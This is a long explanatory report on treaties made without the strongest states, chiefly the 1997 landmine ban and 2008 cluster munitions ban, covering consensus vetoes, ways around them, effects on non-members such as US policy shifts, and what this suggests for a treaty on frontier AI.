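# Arms and environmental treaties made without major powers, and what they suggest for an AI treaty

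## How treaties come to be made without the strongest states

Countries have made several weapons and environmental treaties without the states that mattered most to them. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the landmine ban of 1997 or the cluster munitions ban of 2008. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear weapons ban of 2017. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, went ahead without the United States. Supporters of such treaties argue that they change the behaviour of even the states that stay out. Critics reply that they bind only countries with little to give up. By comparison, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, began with the United States but without China and India, which both joined later.

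### Signing, ratifying and staying out

Most of the vocabulary of treaty-making comes from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty about treaties. Negotiators first adopt a text, which fixes the wording but binds nobody. Governments then sign, but for most large treaties a signature is not consent to the obligations in the text. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, it expresses a willingness to continue the process and obliges the signatory only to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. That duty lapses once the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

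A state usually consents to be bound by ratifying a treaty after signing it. The delay gives its government time to win approval at home, often from a legislature, and to pass any laws the treaty requires. A state that did not sign can still join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. States that have ratified or acceded are called states parties, and those that have only signed, as the United States did with the Kyoto Protocol, are called signatories.

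A treaty's obligations begin only when it enters into force, typically after a set number of states have ratified it. Some treaties also require particular states to ratify, which can let those states block the treaty by staying out. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until every country on a fixed list, including the United States and China, has ratified it, and a quarter of a century later it was still not in force. The landmine ban had no such list and entered into force on 1 March 1999, about fifteen months after governments signed it.

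A joining state may also make a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state alone. The Vienna Convention permits this unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation conflicts with the treaty's basic purpose. Reservations let reluctant states join, but they leave members with different obligations. The landmine ban allows none, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), so a government that wants to keep laying mines on a single border has to stay out.

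Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for an outside state without its consent. Consent to duties must be express and in writing. However, a treaty's rule can become customary international law, and so bind states that never joined, if enough states follow it for long enough in the belief that the law requires it. The United States, for example, signed the Vienna Convention and never ratified it, yet treats much of the text as a statement of custom. Custom is less effective against a determined power, because international lawyers generally accept that a state is not bound by a custom if it objected openly and persistently while the custom was forming.

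### How one state can stop a negotiation

Since a treaty does not bind states that stay outside it, disarmament diplomats have mostly tried to keep the strong states in the negotiations by working through consensus. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper from the UN's disarmament office, defines consensus as the absence of a formal objection. This is a lower bar than unanimity, because a state can dislike much of a text and still let it pass. There is a serious case for this practice, since arms agreements touch on national survival and an agreement that the armed states never accepted may change very little. But because any member can block a text by formally objecting, consensus gives every member a veto.

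In the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, that veto extends even to the programme of work. The Conference's members are the nuclear-weapon states and 60 others. Rule 18 of its rules of procedure (Conference on Disarmament, 2003) requires consensus for every decision, and rule 28 requires a new programme of work each year. So a state that opposes a treaty on, say, fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs) can keep talks from starting by withholding its agreement from the programme, without having to argue against a draft treaty. According to Reaching Critical Will's *No action on CD/1952*, an account of a 2013 Conference session, Pakistan had blocked every draft programme since 2009. The members could rewrite the rules, but that would also take consensus, so any one of them could block the change.

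The Conference has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. Its members acknowledged a "longstanding impasse" in a 2022 decision, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Ebo and Prizeman point out that when one delegation breaks consensus, other governments that share its position can hide behind it and never have to defend that position in public.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose separate protocols restrict particular arms such as blinding lasers, follows the same rule. Its review conference in November 2026 took up autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets with no human involved. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafting almost hour by hour. Løvold plainly wants a treaty, but the sequence of drafts is informative regardless of one's view of a treaty.

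Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening all the operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, under the draft, states would still negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by half past three they were all gone. States would now agree only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of no settled legal status.

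Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 countries would keep talking until 2028, and attributed the outcome to Russia. Løvold describes the United States and Russia weakening the text together, with Russia objecting longest. If Løvold is right, the episode fits the pattern in which one state's visible objections shield another from scrutiny.

### Two ways round the veto

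International law allows some states to make a treaty without waiting for all the others. Under the Vienna Convention, the default rule for adopting a text at an international conference is a two-thirds vote. A majority frustrated by vetoes in one forum can move the negotiation to another where no state has a veto.

Landmine campaigners got their treaty through a stand-alone conference. In the mid-1990s, talks in the CCW had produced only modest limits on mines. Canada then hosted 50 states at a strategy meeting in Ottawa in October 1996, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by inviting governments back in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Formal negotiations opened in Oslo on 1 September 1997. At an earlier meeting in Brussels, Norway, the host, had announced draft rules that let a two-thirds majority decide where consensus proved impossible, so delegations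 arrived knowing they could lose a vote. In December, 122 states signed the treaty. A decade later, delay in the CCW over cluster munitions helped lead another group of like-minded states to negotiate outside it as well.

The alternative is a vote in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. When the Conference on Disarmament could not agree to forward the test-ban treaty in 1996, Australia took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it with India voting against. Russia accepted this but insisted that it set no precedent, and Australia also described the circumstances as exceptional. Even so, supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty used the same route in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. The Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

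The nuclear weapons ban combined the two methods. The UN General Assembly set up a dedicated conference. The conference wrote rules that allowed voting, and in July 2017 it adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. No nuclear-weapon state took part, and the Netherlands, the only NATO member that did, cast the vote against.

A vote settles a treaty's wording but does not make any state a party, so a government that would have used its veto in Geneva simply declines to ratify. The majority gets a stronger text because it no longer has to weaken the wording to get the objector's agreement, but it loses the objector's participation. How much that matters depends on the subject. Ebo and Prizeman suggest that flexible procedures could win broad support for some rules about humanitarian conduct in war, whereas measures on possessing nuclear weapons need the consent of the states that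 possess them. In an October 2017 statement that they reproduce, France said more bluntly that the nuclear ban would not lead anyone to dismantle a weapon. This is hard to dispute as a point about legal effect, but it leaves open whether a treaty can influence outsiders by other means.

### Reaching states that never joined

A treaty might affect an outside state through stigma, costs, or institutions that the state may join later. Nobody can observe what that state would have done without the treaty, so the usable evidence for any of these effects is indirect. It consists of the timing of a change in the state's behaviour, the reasons officials gave for it, and whether the new behaviour lasted through a crisis.

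Stigma is disapproval strong enough that a state or company loses reputation, customers or allies if it uses or makes something. A ban sets a clear rule, many governments publicly accept it, and campaigners can then name whoever breaks it. The stigma would be working if a state outside the treaty had the weapon and a military reason to use it but refrained, even when that reason became pressing.

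A state can endorse a treaty's principles without following them. China declares that it accepts the principles of the landmine ban, yet Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), the summary of the ban campaign's yearly research, lists it among 12 states outside the treaty that develop, produce or acquire mines. When an outside state does show restraint, the treaty is not always the cause. The United States had a moratorium on mine exports for 32 years before breaking it by sending mines to Ukraine in 2024 (Landmine Monitor, 2025). The moratorium therefore began in 1992, five years before the ban existed, so the ban cannot have caused it, though it may have helped to keep it going.

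Imposing economic costs on outsiders can work even if they feel no shame. States parties can refuse to trade in the restricted goods with outsiders, forbid their banks to finance the makers, or withhold materials that an outsider needs. These measures are effective when the members together control a market or a supply that the outsider cannot easily replace, and have very little effect when it can buy and sell elsewhere. They succeed if, for example, a manufacturer closes a production line because its lenders have left, or a government joins because exclusion from trade would hurt more than compliance. The typical failure is leakage, in which the restricted activity moves from members to states outside the treaty. If the total quantity of emissions or weapons stays the same, the treaty has failed on this count, however well its members comply.

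Institutions are the slowest of these. The parties to a treaty meet regularly, agree technical definitions, report on their own conduct, and sometimes set up inspections or a common fund. Governments and national interests change, so a state that objected at first may be willing to join ten years later, and acceding to a working system is much quicker than negotiating a new one. The clearest success would be for a major absent state to accede and accept the substance of the existing rules. A lesser success would be for it to stay outside but copy the treaty's definitions or standards into its own law. An institution that lasts for decades without bringing in or influencing other states has not yet succeeded in this way, though it may still be useful to its members.

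How much any of this has to achieve depends on how much of the problem lies with states outside the treaty. Because of military secrecy, the exact shares for mines and cluster munitions can only be guessed, but the differences between the five treaties are large enough to see without them.

| Treaty | Year agreed | Main absentees | Absentees' share of what the treaty restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
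| Landmine ban | 1997 | United States, Russia, China, India | No firm figure; 12 outside states still develop, produce or acquire mines |
| Cluster munitions ban | 2008 | United States, Russia, China | No firm figure; the absentees include major stockpilers |
| Nuclear weapons ban | 2017 | All nuclear-armed states | All of the weapons |
| Kyoto Protocol | 1997 | United States | The largest emissions of any country in 1997 |
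| Montreal Protocol (contrast case) | 1987 | China and India, both of which later joined | Small in 1987, with growth in prospect |

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A treaty without one of the two countries would leave out a large part of what its drafters wanted to limit, and a treaty without either would cover little of it, much like the nuclear ban in the table. If the talks took place in a forum that decides by consensus, either government could also prevent a strong agreement without walking out. By Løvold's account, the United States helped to weaken the text on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026 by staying in the talks and editing it. Governments that want binding limits on AI may therefore have to choose, as the landmine campaigners did in 1996, between waiting for the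 strongest states and going ahead without them.

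## The 1997 landmine ban and its effect on states outside it

The landmine ban covers antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. Armies lay them to slow infantry, guard borders and stop enemy soldiers from removing anti-tank mines. An ordinary mine stays live for decades, so it can kill a farmer long after a war ends. In 1997 the Norwegian Nobel Committee thought there were probably more than a hundred million of them in the ground, according to Global Rift. The ban doesn't cover anti-tank mines or mines that a soldier sets off by remote control, which later became important in the American case.

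### The exceptions the United States wanted

In May 1996, before campaigners gave up on the consensus talks in Geneva, the members of the CCW agreed there that antipersonnel mines must be detectable, that those scattered from aircraft or artillery must destroy or disable themselves after a time, and that armies must record where they lay mines. Armies that relied on the mines could accept these rules because they left the weapon legal. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of non-governmental groups, wanted a complete ban. Axworthy's invitation that October gave the campaign a deadline and a group of governments to work with. Canada's Library of Parliament, which Global Rift cites, attributes the process's success to the partnership between the campaign and these governments, a bloc of like-minded small and middle powers, and the decision to bypass the UN's consensus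 bodies.

*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes President Bill Clinton as an early champion of a ban. But at the Oslo negotiations in September 1997, his officials asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, where American and South Korean commanders counted on mines to slow an invasion from the north. They also wanted to keep antipersonnel mines that came packaged with anti-tank mines, to postpone some duties for nine years, and to let a state withdraw while under attack.

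The other delegations refused. If they had exempted one dangerous border, they would have struggled to turn down other countries with dangerous borders. The two-thirds voting rule also meant that the United States could not block the treaty alone. Clinton announced on 17 September that the United States would not sign, and the conference adopted the treaty the next day.

In October, two months before the signing in Ottawa, the Nobel Committee awarded the Peace Prize to the ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams. The treaty needed 40 ratifications to take effect and received them within ten months of the signing. It took effect sooner after signing than any earlier multilateral arms treaty.

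### What the members did

A state party promises "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. It has four years to destroy its stocks and ten to clear the mined land it controls. It can ask the other members for more time to clear land but not to destroy stocks. It may keep a few mines for training deminers. It must report every year on its progress and enforce the ban at home with criminal penalties. More than 50 members have never passed adequate laws, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the full edition of the campaign's yearly report.

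The treaty had 162 members in November 2026, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), the demining charity Mines Advisory Group's summary of the latest edition. Five countries near Russia had left by then, and Lebanon, Tonga and the Marshall Islands had recently joined.

Members have largely kept their promise to destroy their stockpiles. Global Rift reports from the 2026 edition that 94 countries have finished destroying theirs, more than 55 million mines in total. Nearly all the other members had none to destroy. The exceptions are Greece, which missed its 2008 deadline, and Ukraine, which missed its 2010 deadline. Armies would probably have scrapped some aging mines anyway, but it seems very unlikely that 94 governments would have destroyed all their stocks without a treaty.

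Clearing land has gone more slowly. Thirty-two member states have cleared every known minefield, most recently Croatia in March 2026. Ninety-nine states had mined land in 1999. By 2024 the count was down to 57 states and other areas, though the 2026 edition, which includes suspected contamination, lists at least 65. Of the 32 members that still had clearance deadlines in 2025, 26 had been working to finish clearance for 20 years or more.

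Even so, 95% of the land cleared of mines in 2025 lay in member states, though members made up only a little over half of the contaminated places on the 2024 list. Deminers cleared about 163 square kilometres that year and destroyed 115,453 antipersonnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), which is also the source of the 95% figure. The treaty gives members deadlines and a right to seek help from donors, which must explain part of the gap. Some mined countries outside the treaty, such as Myanmar and the two Koreas, are also still fighting or still want their minefields. The United States has for years been the largest donor to demining, although it has declined to ban antipersonnel mines.

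### Fewer producers and very little open trade

More than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines, and as many as 40 of them have stopped. Most of those that stopped were treaty members, which had promised to do so, though campaigners often cite the decline as evidence of the treaty's reach. ICBL-CMC names only four non-members that stopped production: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. Of the 12 non-members still on its list of producers, four (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) appear to be actively making or developing mines. The other eight are listed because they have not renounced production.

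The trade in mines is better evidence, because states outside the treaty had been major exporters. During the 1990s Russia, China, India, Israel, South Korea and others joined the United States in announcing limits on exports, and open sales almost stopped. But several of these limits, like the American moratorium, came before the treaty, so they look more like a response to the campaign and to UN resolutions calling for export moratoria than to the treaty itself. Exporters also had fewer customers once most of the world's governments had promised not to buy mines, so they lost less revenue by limiting sales.

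The limits have weakened lately. Iran advertised antipersonnel mines for export in 2024 or 2025, and the United States sent mines to Ukraine.

### Thirty years of American policy

Of the states outside the ban, the United States has the fullest record, because each administration published its landmine policy. The country stopped exporting antipersonnel mines before the ban existed and, according to Amnesty International USA, has not produced any since 1997. Its forces used them in the 1991 Gulf War and are known to have used them only once in the following decades, in Afghanistan in 2002.

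In 1998 Clinton set a target of joining the treaty in 2006 if the Pentagon could find suitable alternatives. George W. Bush dropped the target in 2004 and decided instead to phase out "persistent" mines, which have no mechanism to destroy or disable themselves, and keep the rest.

Barack Obama moved the United States back towards the treaty. On 27 June 2014, the last day of a conference of the treaty's members in Mozambique, American officials announced that the country would no longer produce or acquire antipersonnel mines. They also promised to look "diligently" for solutions that would "ultimately" let it join, Just Security reported. In September they ruled out using the mines anywhere except the Korean peninsula, according to the Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines*. The decision to announce the new policy at a meeting of the treaty's members suggests that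 the government gave the treaty some weight.

Donald Trump cancelled Obama's policy on 31 January 2020. Human Rights Watch (2020) called the decision a retrograde step. The change let commanders use non-persistent mines anywhere in major contingencies or "exceptional circumstances", and allowed production to resume.

In June 2022 Joe Biden reversed US policy again. The Washington Times (2022) reported that the military would stop developing, producing and exporting the mines, and would destroy any it did not need for South Korea's defence. Biden's officials took some of their wording from the treaty, writing that the United States would not "assist, encourage, or induce" anyone outside the Korean context to do what the treaty forbids.

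The Biden administration kept its promise for 29 months. On 20 November 2024 it announced that it would send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, and on 2 December it announced a second transfer. Officials called this a "limited exception". Ukraine was a party to the treaty, so the United States was helping a member break the rule that Biden had promised to respect.

Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, went further on 2 December 2025. His memorandum (Department of War, 2025) withdrew the policy that carried out Biden's limits, ordered a replacement within 90 days and set interim rules. Commanders may use non-persistent mines without geographic limits. The services may produce new ones, and may destroy only those that are unsafe or no longer work. Hegseth argued that mines let fewer troops channel an enemy into places where American firepower can reach it.

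American forces still may not use persistent mines, and every mine they activate must self-destruct within 30 days. Hegseth attributed the legally required part of these limits to the CCW's 1996 protocol, which the United States has accepted. Campaigners had rejected that protocol as too weak, but it still constrains the United States in 2026. The ban has no legal force there, and its political influence depends on who is president.

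In March 2026 American aircraft appear to have scattered mines in Iran. Four munitions experts identified American anti-tank mines in photographs from a residential area near Shiraz, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026). Iranian state media reported at least one death. The treaty does not cover anti-tank mines, and the photographs showed no antipersonnel mines. But Gator, the system that drops these mines from aircraft, often uses dispensers that hold both types. The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) identified a Gator dispenser in official photographs of American jets. It normally contains 72 anti-tank and 22 antipersonnel mines, though the article suggested the military might have removed the antipersonnel mines to spare civilians.

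If the military did remove the antipersonnel mines, the stigma may still have influenced that decision after the policy changed. If it did not, this was the first known American use of antipersonnel mines since 2002, and it involved the kind of mixed system that American negotiators had tried to exempt in Oslo. US Central Command declined to comment on the photographs. In April, a month after the 90-day deadline, Human Rights Watch asked in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) which mines the aircraft had dropped and what American policy now was.

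US landmine policy changed with the party in the White House, but practice changed less. The United States kept its export moratorium until 2024, and it is not known to have used antipersonnel mines during Trump's first term, although he gave commanders permission to. It therefore followed most of the treaty's rules for about two decades without being legally bound by them.

### Russia, Myanmar and other users

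Other states outside the treaty showed less restraint. Myanmar's army has used antipersonnel mines every year since the Monitor began publishing in 1999. Russia laid them in Chechnya, and India and Pakistan mined their border very heavily during the standoff of 2001–2002. Global Rift writes that for years even the major holdouts largely avoided using mines, but this describes the 2010s much better than the treaty's first years. According to Amnesty International USA, only the government forces of Syria, Myanmar and North Korea used mines in the five years or so before Trump's 2020 policy.

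That lull ended with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russian forces have since laid antipersonnel mines across large areas, the biggest failure of the stigma so far. Russia had the mines and a pressing military reason to use them, and the disapproval of more than 160 governments did not stop it. The 2026 edition of the Monitor also found new use by Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

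Campaigners have also tried to reach armed groups, which cannot join a treaty. Since 1997, at least 70 have promised to stop using antipersonnel mines. But ICBL-CMC recorded no new promises between January 2024 and October 2025, and over roughly the same period armed groups used mines in ten member states.

### What the casualty figures can show

The Monitor recorded roughly 9,000 deaths and injuries in 1999 and fewer than 3,500 in 2013, the lowest total in the series. The number climbed to about 9,000 in 2016, during wars in Afghanistan, Libya, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen, and fell to 4,710 in 2022. It rose to 6,279 in 2024 and to 6,929 in 2025, the most since 2020. At least 1,955 of the 2025 casualties died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). About 84% were civilians.

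The casualty series alone cannot show that the treaty caused the fall to 2013 or that its recent troubles caused the later rise, partly because the series also counts casualties from weapons the treaty doesn't ban, including anti-tank mines and unexploded shells and bombs. In 2024, factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 of the recorded casualties, about a quarter. Improvised mines, mostly the work of armed groups, caused 2,077. The treaty bans these too if a victim sets them off, but a government's signature does little to stop an insurgent from building one.

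A few wars also account for much of the total, with Myanmar and Syria making up half of all casualties in 2025. Myanmar had never accepted the ban, and its civil war caused casualties there to rise sharply. The count went from 545 in 2022 to 2,029 in 2024, according to BNI's *Myanmar records world’s highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor*. That increase is nearly as large as the worldwide increase over the same two years.

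A year's casualties can also come from mines laid long before. Syria's casualties rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, mainly because people were going home after the fall of the Assad government, often to or across land that soldiers had mined years earlier. The Monitor also counts only recorded cases, so its total depends on how well hospitals, deminers and journalists can work in a war zone. The true figure for Myanmar is probably higher than the recorded one.

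The figure for factory-made mines alone is more useful. It tripled between 2020 and 2024, to its highest level since 2011. This rise fits the evidence that armies are using mines again, but it still cannot show how many people such mines would have hurt without the treaty.

### Stigma, or a weapon that armies no longer needed

In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), an early account of the stigma, the political scientist Richard Price traced how campaigners made a routine piece of military equipment shameful. They made mines a political issue by publicising the injuries surgeons and deminers were seeing, and they worked through sympathetic officials. They tied their case to principles governments already accepted, above all that armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians, and compared mines to chemical weapons. They also reversed the burden of proof, so that governments that wanted to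 keep mines had to explain why they needed them.

Price's evidence is mainly how quickly governments changed their policies in the mid-1990s and what officials said at the time. Many governments seem to have changed because countries they wanted to resemble already had. This evidence is persuasive about how the stigma arose, but Price was writing within months of the signing, so it can't show much about how strong the stigma would be in a war.

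Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) covers the later period, examining how states outside the landmine ban and the treaty that created the International Criminal Court behaved and how they explained their behavior. Bower argues that a treaty can change what other governments expect even when the strongest states reject it, so that a great power has to defend itself against a standard it did not choose. Obama's announcement in Mozambique fits this account well, as does the language Biden's officials borrowed in 2022. US allies added to the pressure. In 2025, before the five withdrawals, every other NATO member belonged to the treaty and so could not lawfully help American forces lay antipersonnel mines.

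The rival explanation is that armies stopped using mines because they were no longer useful. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found no evidence that the roughly 118,000 mines American forces scattered in the Gulf War had affected the enemy. It also reported that some commanders disliked the mines because they restricted the movement of their own troops. In the counter-insurgency wars that followed, American soldiers patrolled far more often than they held a line against infantry. As late as January 2024, the commander of Latvia's armed forces said that far more efficient weapons than mines were available. About a year later, Latvia's government decided to leave the treaty.

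On this view, restraint required almost no sacrifice from states outside the treaty. The exception for Korea supports this reading, because Obama and Biden gave up mines everywhere except the Korean Peninsula, the only place where American commanders had a definite plan to use them.

Low military value is not the whole explanation, though. A government that merely has no use for a weapon can leave it in a warehouse. It does not need to promise never to make more, destroy its stocks or tell a conference of treaty members that it hopes to join them. Obama and Biden did some or all of these things despite objections from people who thought mines were still useful. The stigma most likely made the difference where the military benefit was small or doubtful, but not where commanders thought it was large.

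Statistical comparisons between members and outsiders are of limited help in measuring the treaty's effect, because governments chose whether to join. The outsiders include India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas, which would probably have laid more mines than most members even without a treaty. Individual outsiders' wartime decisions are better evidence, and the recent ones count against the idea that the treaty's stigma restrains states that haven't joined. Russia used antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine in 2022, and in 2024 the United States decided that Ukraine's need for mines outweighed the US policy against supplying them.

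## The 2008 cluster munitions ban, and use and transfers by states outside it

Armies valued cluster munitions more than landmines, so restraint by states outside the 2008 ban would be stronger evidence than restraint on landmines that a treaty can influence outsiders. A cluster munition is a shell, rocket, missile or bomb that opens in the air and scatters small explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Gunners fire them at targets too spread out for one ordinary shell to cover, such as infantry, artillery batteries and columns of vehicles.

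### The dud problem

Many submunitions fail to explode on landing and can then kill people for decades, much as landmines do. The M26, an American artillery rocket, carries 644 of them, and its launcher fires twelve rockets in about a minute. If 5% of the submunitions fail, one salvo leaves almost 400 unexploded on the ground. Failures are more common in mud, snow or branches than on the hard, flat ground of a test range.

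UN deminers estimated that Israel fired up to four million submunitions into southern Lebanon during the 2006 war, most of them in the last three days, and that up to a million did not explode. One Israeli model, the M85, had a self-destruct mechanism in case it failed to explode on impact, and its makers put the dud rate at about 1%. Researchers working with the charity Norwegian People's Aid found rates closer to 10% on the ground. After that, governments that wanted to ban only the unreliable models had trouble defending the use of a dud rate to decide which models to ban.

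### The Oslo Process and what the treaty bans

In November 2006 the members of the CCW declined to open negotiations on a cluster munitions treaty, and Norway announced that it would start talks elsewhere. At a conference in Oslo in February 2007, a group of governments promised to conclude a binding treaty by 2008, according to the United Nations record of the negotiations. On 30 May 2008 in Dublin, 107 states adopted the text without a vote, although the rules allowed a two-thirds vote. The treaty took effect on 1 August 2010.

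The treaty bars members from using, developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring cluster munitions, or helping anyone else to do so. Members have eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land. The treaty defines a cluster munition as one designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It exempts a weapon only if it has fewer than ten submunitions and each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and to deactivate itself. A few anti-tank shells that release two guided submunitions meet these conditions. The treaty also excludes mines, so it does not cover the American Gator system that appeared over Iran in 2026.

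The United States preferred a weaker agreement that the main military powers could accept. In 2011 it backed a CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. Many members of the 2008 treaty opposed the protocol because it would have given the remaining weapons legal approval, and the talks failed. *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*, the Cluster Munition Coalition's yearly report, records no formal proposal to reopen them. The failure left the United States and Russia bound by no cluster munitions treaty equivalent to the CCW's 1996 landmine rules, which still limit what American forces may do.

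### Fighting alongside states that use the weapon

Many of the governments in Dublin were American allies, and they worried that their soldiers could face prosecution if an American aircraft dropped cluster bombs during a joint operation. As a compromise, Article 21 lets members' forces join military operations with outside states that might use cluster munitions, but members must make their "best efforts" to discourage outside states from using them. Members still may not use, make, stockpile or transfer the weapons themselves, or expressly request a cluster strike when the choice of munition is entirely theirs.

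The article does not settle whether a member's officers may help plan an attack in which an ally uses cluster munitions, or whether its government may let the ally store them on its territory. Canada's 2014 law lets Canadian officers on joint operations authorise activities that may involve an ally's use of the weapon. Australia's law lets foreign forces keep cluster munitions at bases in Australia and move them through the country. Dozens of other members maintain that deliberate help is still illegal. Mali argued against including the article, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*.

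The treaty permits cooperation "notwithstanding" its main prohibitions, which favours the permissive reading, but it is hard to see how a government could discourage the use of cluster munitions while helping an ally to deliver them.

### What the members gave up

The treaty had 112 parties and 12 signatories in September 2026. According to Mines Action Canada (2026), 42 parties have destroyed all their declared stocks, which totaled 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions. Peru was the last to finish, in December 2023. Some of these countries, including Britain, France and the Netherlands, gave up weapons they had used in war. But the United States, which has not joined the treaty, told Congress in 2004 that it held about 730 million submunitions, roughly four times as many as all the members have destroyed.

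The Monitor has not confirmed that any member has used, produced or transferred cluster munitions since joining the treaty. Someone used them in Mali, a member, in May 2026, but it is still unclear what happened. Mine Action Review, which assesses clearance work, thinks Africa Corps, a Russian force supporting the Malian army, may have supplied them. It argues that Mali would be responsible even if Russian personnel had fired them.

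Members have been less thorough about their other duties. Only about half regularly file the required yearly reports, and 33 have passed laws specifically to carry out the treaty, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German edition of the Monitor's main findings. In 2025 members with contaminated land declared 114 square kilometres safe, 15% more than the year before, but none finished clearing its territory.

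### American policy and the arms industry before 2022

In June 2008, three weeks after the Dublin conference, the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, approved a policy that described cluster munitions as legitimate and militarily useful. But it would limit American forces after 2018 to models that left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded, a standard that almost nothing in the stockpile met. Congress has renewed a moratorium on exports every year since 2009, according to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026). The only confirmed American use between the 2003 invasion of Iraq and 2022 was a strike in Yemen in 2009.

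The timing suggests that the treaty influenced Gates, though he chose the kind of dud-rate standard that the Oslo governments had rejected. In November 2017, thirteen months before the deadline, the deputy defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, abandoned Gates's policy. The military had not acquired enough safer replacements, and commanders wanted to keep the old stocks for a possible war in Korea. Shanahan's policy let them keep using those stocks until replacements arrived, with no end date. Like the landmine policies, Gates's policy lasted only while officials thought a major ground war was unlikely.

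Investors put pressure on the manufacturers. Norway's state pension fund began excluding companies that made cluster munitions in 2005. Belgium outlawed investment in them in 2007, and about ten other countries later passed similar laws. In August 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced it would stop making its Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an anti-vehicle bomb that the treaty bans. It said that it sold the weapon mainly abroad and that the political climate had made it hard to get American export approvals. Three months earlier, the Obama administration had suspended deliveries to Saudi Arabia, whose coalition had used the bombs in Yemen.

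Textron's departure is probably the best example of the ban hurting a company outside it, but the company blamed lost export approvals, which had more to do with the war in Yemen than with its lenders. When investors exclude a company, production can also just move to another one. In 2020 the South Korean group Hanwha transferred its cluster munitions business to a separate company, which helped Hanwha attract European investors. The Monitor's 2026 edition still found evidence of new production in South Korea.

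The ban has had little visible effect on producer countries that have not joined it. According to the Cluster Munition Coalition, 18 countries have stopped making cluster munitions, and all but Argentina have joined the treaty. Another 18 countries, all outside the treaty, still make them or have not renounced making them.

### Russia and Ukraine

Five years after the treaty took effect, the British campaign group Article 36 argued in *Preventing human suffering from cluster bombs* that the ban had made use much less likely. But Syria's army, which Russia supported, had been using cluster munitions repeatedly since 2012. Any restraining effect was therefore uneven well before the war in Ukraine.

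Russia used cluster munitions in Ukraine from the first day of its full-scale invasion in February 2022, when a missile carrying submunitions hit the grounds of a hospital in Vuhledar. By June 2025 Ukraine's foreign ministry had counted 5,974 cases of Russian use. That count comes from one side in the war, but independent investigators have documented many attacks, including one on the city of Sumy in April 2025 that killed 35 people. Ukraine also began using them, apparently in March 2022, and does not deny it.

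North Korea has helped supply Russia with cluster munitions. In 2025 investigators found submunitions with Korean markings in Ukrainian-held territory. The Monitor could not at first determine whether North Korean or Russian troops had fired them. By its 2026 edition it had evidence of a transfer to Russia, although the timing of the deliveries remained unclear.

### The American transfers

Ukraine asked the United States for cluster munitions in 2022. Joe Biden's administration did not agree until July 2023, when Ukraine was running short of ordinary artillery shells. American officials said that no more than 2.35% of the submunitions in the chosen shells would fail to explode, and Ukraine promised in writing not to fire them into cities. The claimed dud rate was still more than twice the limit in the US export moratorium. Human Rights Watch reported that Biden bypassed the moratorium using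 a legal provision for aid that a president judges "vital" to American security. By October 2024 the United States had announced at least seven transfers without disclosing how many weapons it sent.

Some of the transferred munitions crossed Germany, a party to the treaty, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Major Findings Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025). Whether Germany broke the treaty by allowing this depends on how the dispute over assistance is resolved. Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who had signed the treaty as foreign minister in 2008 and was Germany's president by 2023, still supported the ban but said that Germany could not stand in the Americans' way. Britain, Canada and Spain also repeated their opposition to the weapon, which arguably met their duty to discourage use but did not stop the transfers.

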